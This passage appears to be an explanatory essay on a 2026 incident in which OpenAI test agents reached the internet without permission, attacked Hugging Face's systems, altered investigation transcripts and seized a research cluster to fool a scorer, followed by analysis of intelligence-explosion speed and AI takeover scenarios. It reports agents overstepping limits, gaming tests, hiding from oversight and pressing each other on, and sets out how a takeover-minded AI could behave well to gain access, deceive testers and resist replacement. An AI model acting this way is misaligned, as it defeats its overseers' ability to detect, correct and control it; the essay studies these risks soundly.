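| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | One OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
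| 4–8 July | Overloaded the service that held the board | Repaired the service, which wiped the board |
| 8 July | Rebuilt the board and got back online | Restarted the tests |
| 11 July | Entered Hugging Face's main systems | Hugging Face began or would soon begin to respond |
| 13 July | Turned back to OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | Continued inside OpenAI | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it |
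| 19 July | Gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |

The alert came eleven days after the agents returned to the internet. OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day, so nearly all of the delay came from noticing and understanding the problem. The people who handled the July outage didn't realise that agents had been communicating, even though another team had seen signs of it in May. They fixed what looked like an ordinary security problem, and the agents were back online by the day they finished the repairs.

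Hugging Face removed the agents after about two and a half days. Accounts differ on when it detected them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a newspaper report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week", and the attack ended on the Monday. Depending on the account, most of the time went to either detecting the attack or stopping it. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

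The agents dealt with each other much faster. When one hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board considered alerting OpenAI, but none did. The whistleblowers in DeepMind's contest, by contrast, did warn people.

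AI can also speed up the defence. Hugging Face first spotted the attack with the help of a language model, then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. But it had to switch to an open model because the commercial models it tried first had safeguards that blocked its requests and didn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research had so much data that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were, according to METR (2026), "often-unreliable".

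An automatic halt might have saved most of the eleven days, but it would have needed information the agents couldn't alter and controls they couldn't reach. Axios reports that the agents had changed parts of about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined. By the end, they also had full control of a cluster that ran some of OpenAI's test environments. A halt that relied on those records or that cluster could have failed.

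### When history runs ten times as fast

Governments would have to make some of the decisions, and many of their procedures can't easily be sped up. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They illustrate this by imagining the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

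MacAskill and Moorhouse expect "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up but human thought, conversation and learning mostly don't. If everything went ten times as fast, including people, the same decisions would just come sooner. They compare the asymmetric case to a century of normal technological change in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Many institutions also follow fixed schedules, such as election calendars.

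They accept that AI advisers could speed up and improve decisions. But people would still have to understand the advice and agree on it, and in a takeover they might not be able to trust the adviser. A government could save time by deciding in advance, as the Chicago exchange did, or by letting one official order a shutdown. That would work best for dangers someone had foreseen.

In September 2026, a group of leading AI researchers and policy experts warned that an intelligence explosion might fit a year's worth of advances into weeks, and that once one begins, "the window for action may close." The group includes OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton, according to Olson (2026) in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. They estimate that once AI can do research at an expert's level, a single developer could run the equivalent of millions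 of top researchers.

If a year of progress took four weeks, the 113 days between the date of Anthropic's July models and METR's review of them would equal about four years of progress at the old pace. The 11 days OpenAI took to notice its agents would equal nearly five months.

The paper says an explosion of this kind is far from certain, because shortages of computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it. It recommends that governments see more of how companies automate their research, require incident reports, and have ways to pause some of the work. Governments would need to set these up beforehand, since a reporting law that took a year to pass would be little help with an explosion that took weeks.

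### Would a slower takeover be easier to stop?

A slow takeover should give people more chances to notice it. If somebody had, say, a 20% chance each month of finding clear evidence of what the AI is doing (an invented figure), the AI would have an 80% chance of staying hidden for one month, 26% for six months and 7% for a year. A longer plan is also likely to involve more people and leave more records, and researchers can use the time to improve their monitoring.

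But this assumes that the AI does something suspicious every month. If it only did excellent work, there might be nothing to find, and each month of good behaviour could earn it more access. It could wait while people unknowingly completed the slow steps of the takeover for it, by giving it the money, machines and authority it needed.

Testing may not expose such an AI. In one of his November lectures, Christiano said AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. An AI that behaved well during a 90-day wait might therefore behave differently afterwards.

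An AI could also act through human institutions. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that a hostile AI could recruit human allies or exploit conflicts between people. If a government then tried to shut it down, the AI could confuse the public about whether the danger came from the AI itself, a government abusing it or a technology company. Even if experts understood the takeover, politicians and courts might spend months arguing about who was to blame.

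Waiting is also risky for the AI. Developers often replace their leading models within months, and the next model might have different goals or be better at exposing the old one. An AI that expected to be replaced soon would have to act early, persuade people to keep it, or make sure its successors shared its goals. Longer intervals between models would reduce this pressure but also give evaluators more time to look for signs of tampering.

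So the value of a delay depends partly on whether people use it to look for hidden goals and limit what AI controls. If they instead give the same AI more authority during that time, the AI may gain more from the delay than they do.

### Christiano's warnings

Christiano's forecasts attracted attention partly because he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually. He led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In September 2026, Semafor quoted him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Two months later he told an audience in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin,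 2026) reports his estimate for a shorter period.

He also told Dwarkesh Patel that there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (summarised in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*). Because the 10% is a forecast of AI actually taking over, the two figures together suggest that if such an AI arrived within the year, the chance of a takeover in that time would be roughly three in ten. I can't be more exact because the 10% may allow for companies slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

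One of Christiano's reasons is the way companies train AI. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). OpenAI's agents did this in July, when they attacked another company to fool a scorer. Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current method has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

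He also argues that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still be so capable that people would have little chance of competing with or controlling it. If he is right, the slow real-world learning that some critics expect would not protect people for long.

His other main reason is that if China stole a leading American model during an intelligence explosion, the American companies might be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. He therefore wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets safe.

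These numbers are one expert's judgement, and no calculation can confirm them. The one-year forecast also depends on AI research continuing to accelerate, which Anthropic's published evidence doesn't yet establish.

### Who would run the power stations?

Some sceptics expect the dangerous capabilities to arrive much later. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would give governments well over a decade to prepare. Both still think society needs a plan. They also disagree about how AI systems would treat people if they vastly outnumbered them, and about how much it matters that today's systems mostly behave well.

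In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that intelligence is not the same as power. An AI would normally have to work reliably in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones, so people would have many opportunities to catch a faulty system. This argument is good if the AI is erratic or misunderstands its instructions, but much weaker if it behaves well in order to be promoted.

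A quick takeover may also be physically difficult, because an AI needs electricity, replacement chips and repairs, and people provide nearly all of them. If it attacked those people before it had enough robots to replace them, it might soon stop running. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed, but maintaining a power station is much harder.

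The July incident supports the sceptics to some extent. Most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions at Hugging Face failed, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The agents sometimes got in each other's way, and their work did nothing to improve their test scores. A network of companies and governments fighting back would have been a much harder target. But the agents were only trying to pass a test, and future systems could be more capable and better coordinated.

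The physical obstacles make it hard to believe that an AI could replace humanity within days of leaving a laboratory. They matter less for a takeover as Christiano defines it, because the AI would need people's labour but not their consent. Dictators also rely on such labour. Engineers have often kept power stations running after a coup because their own families need electricity.
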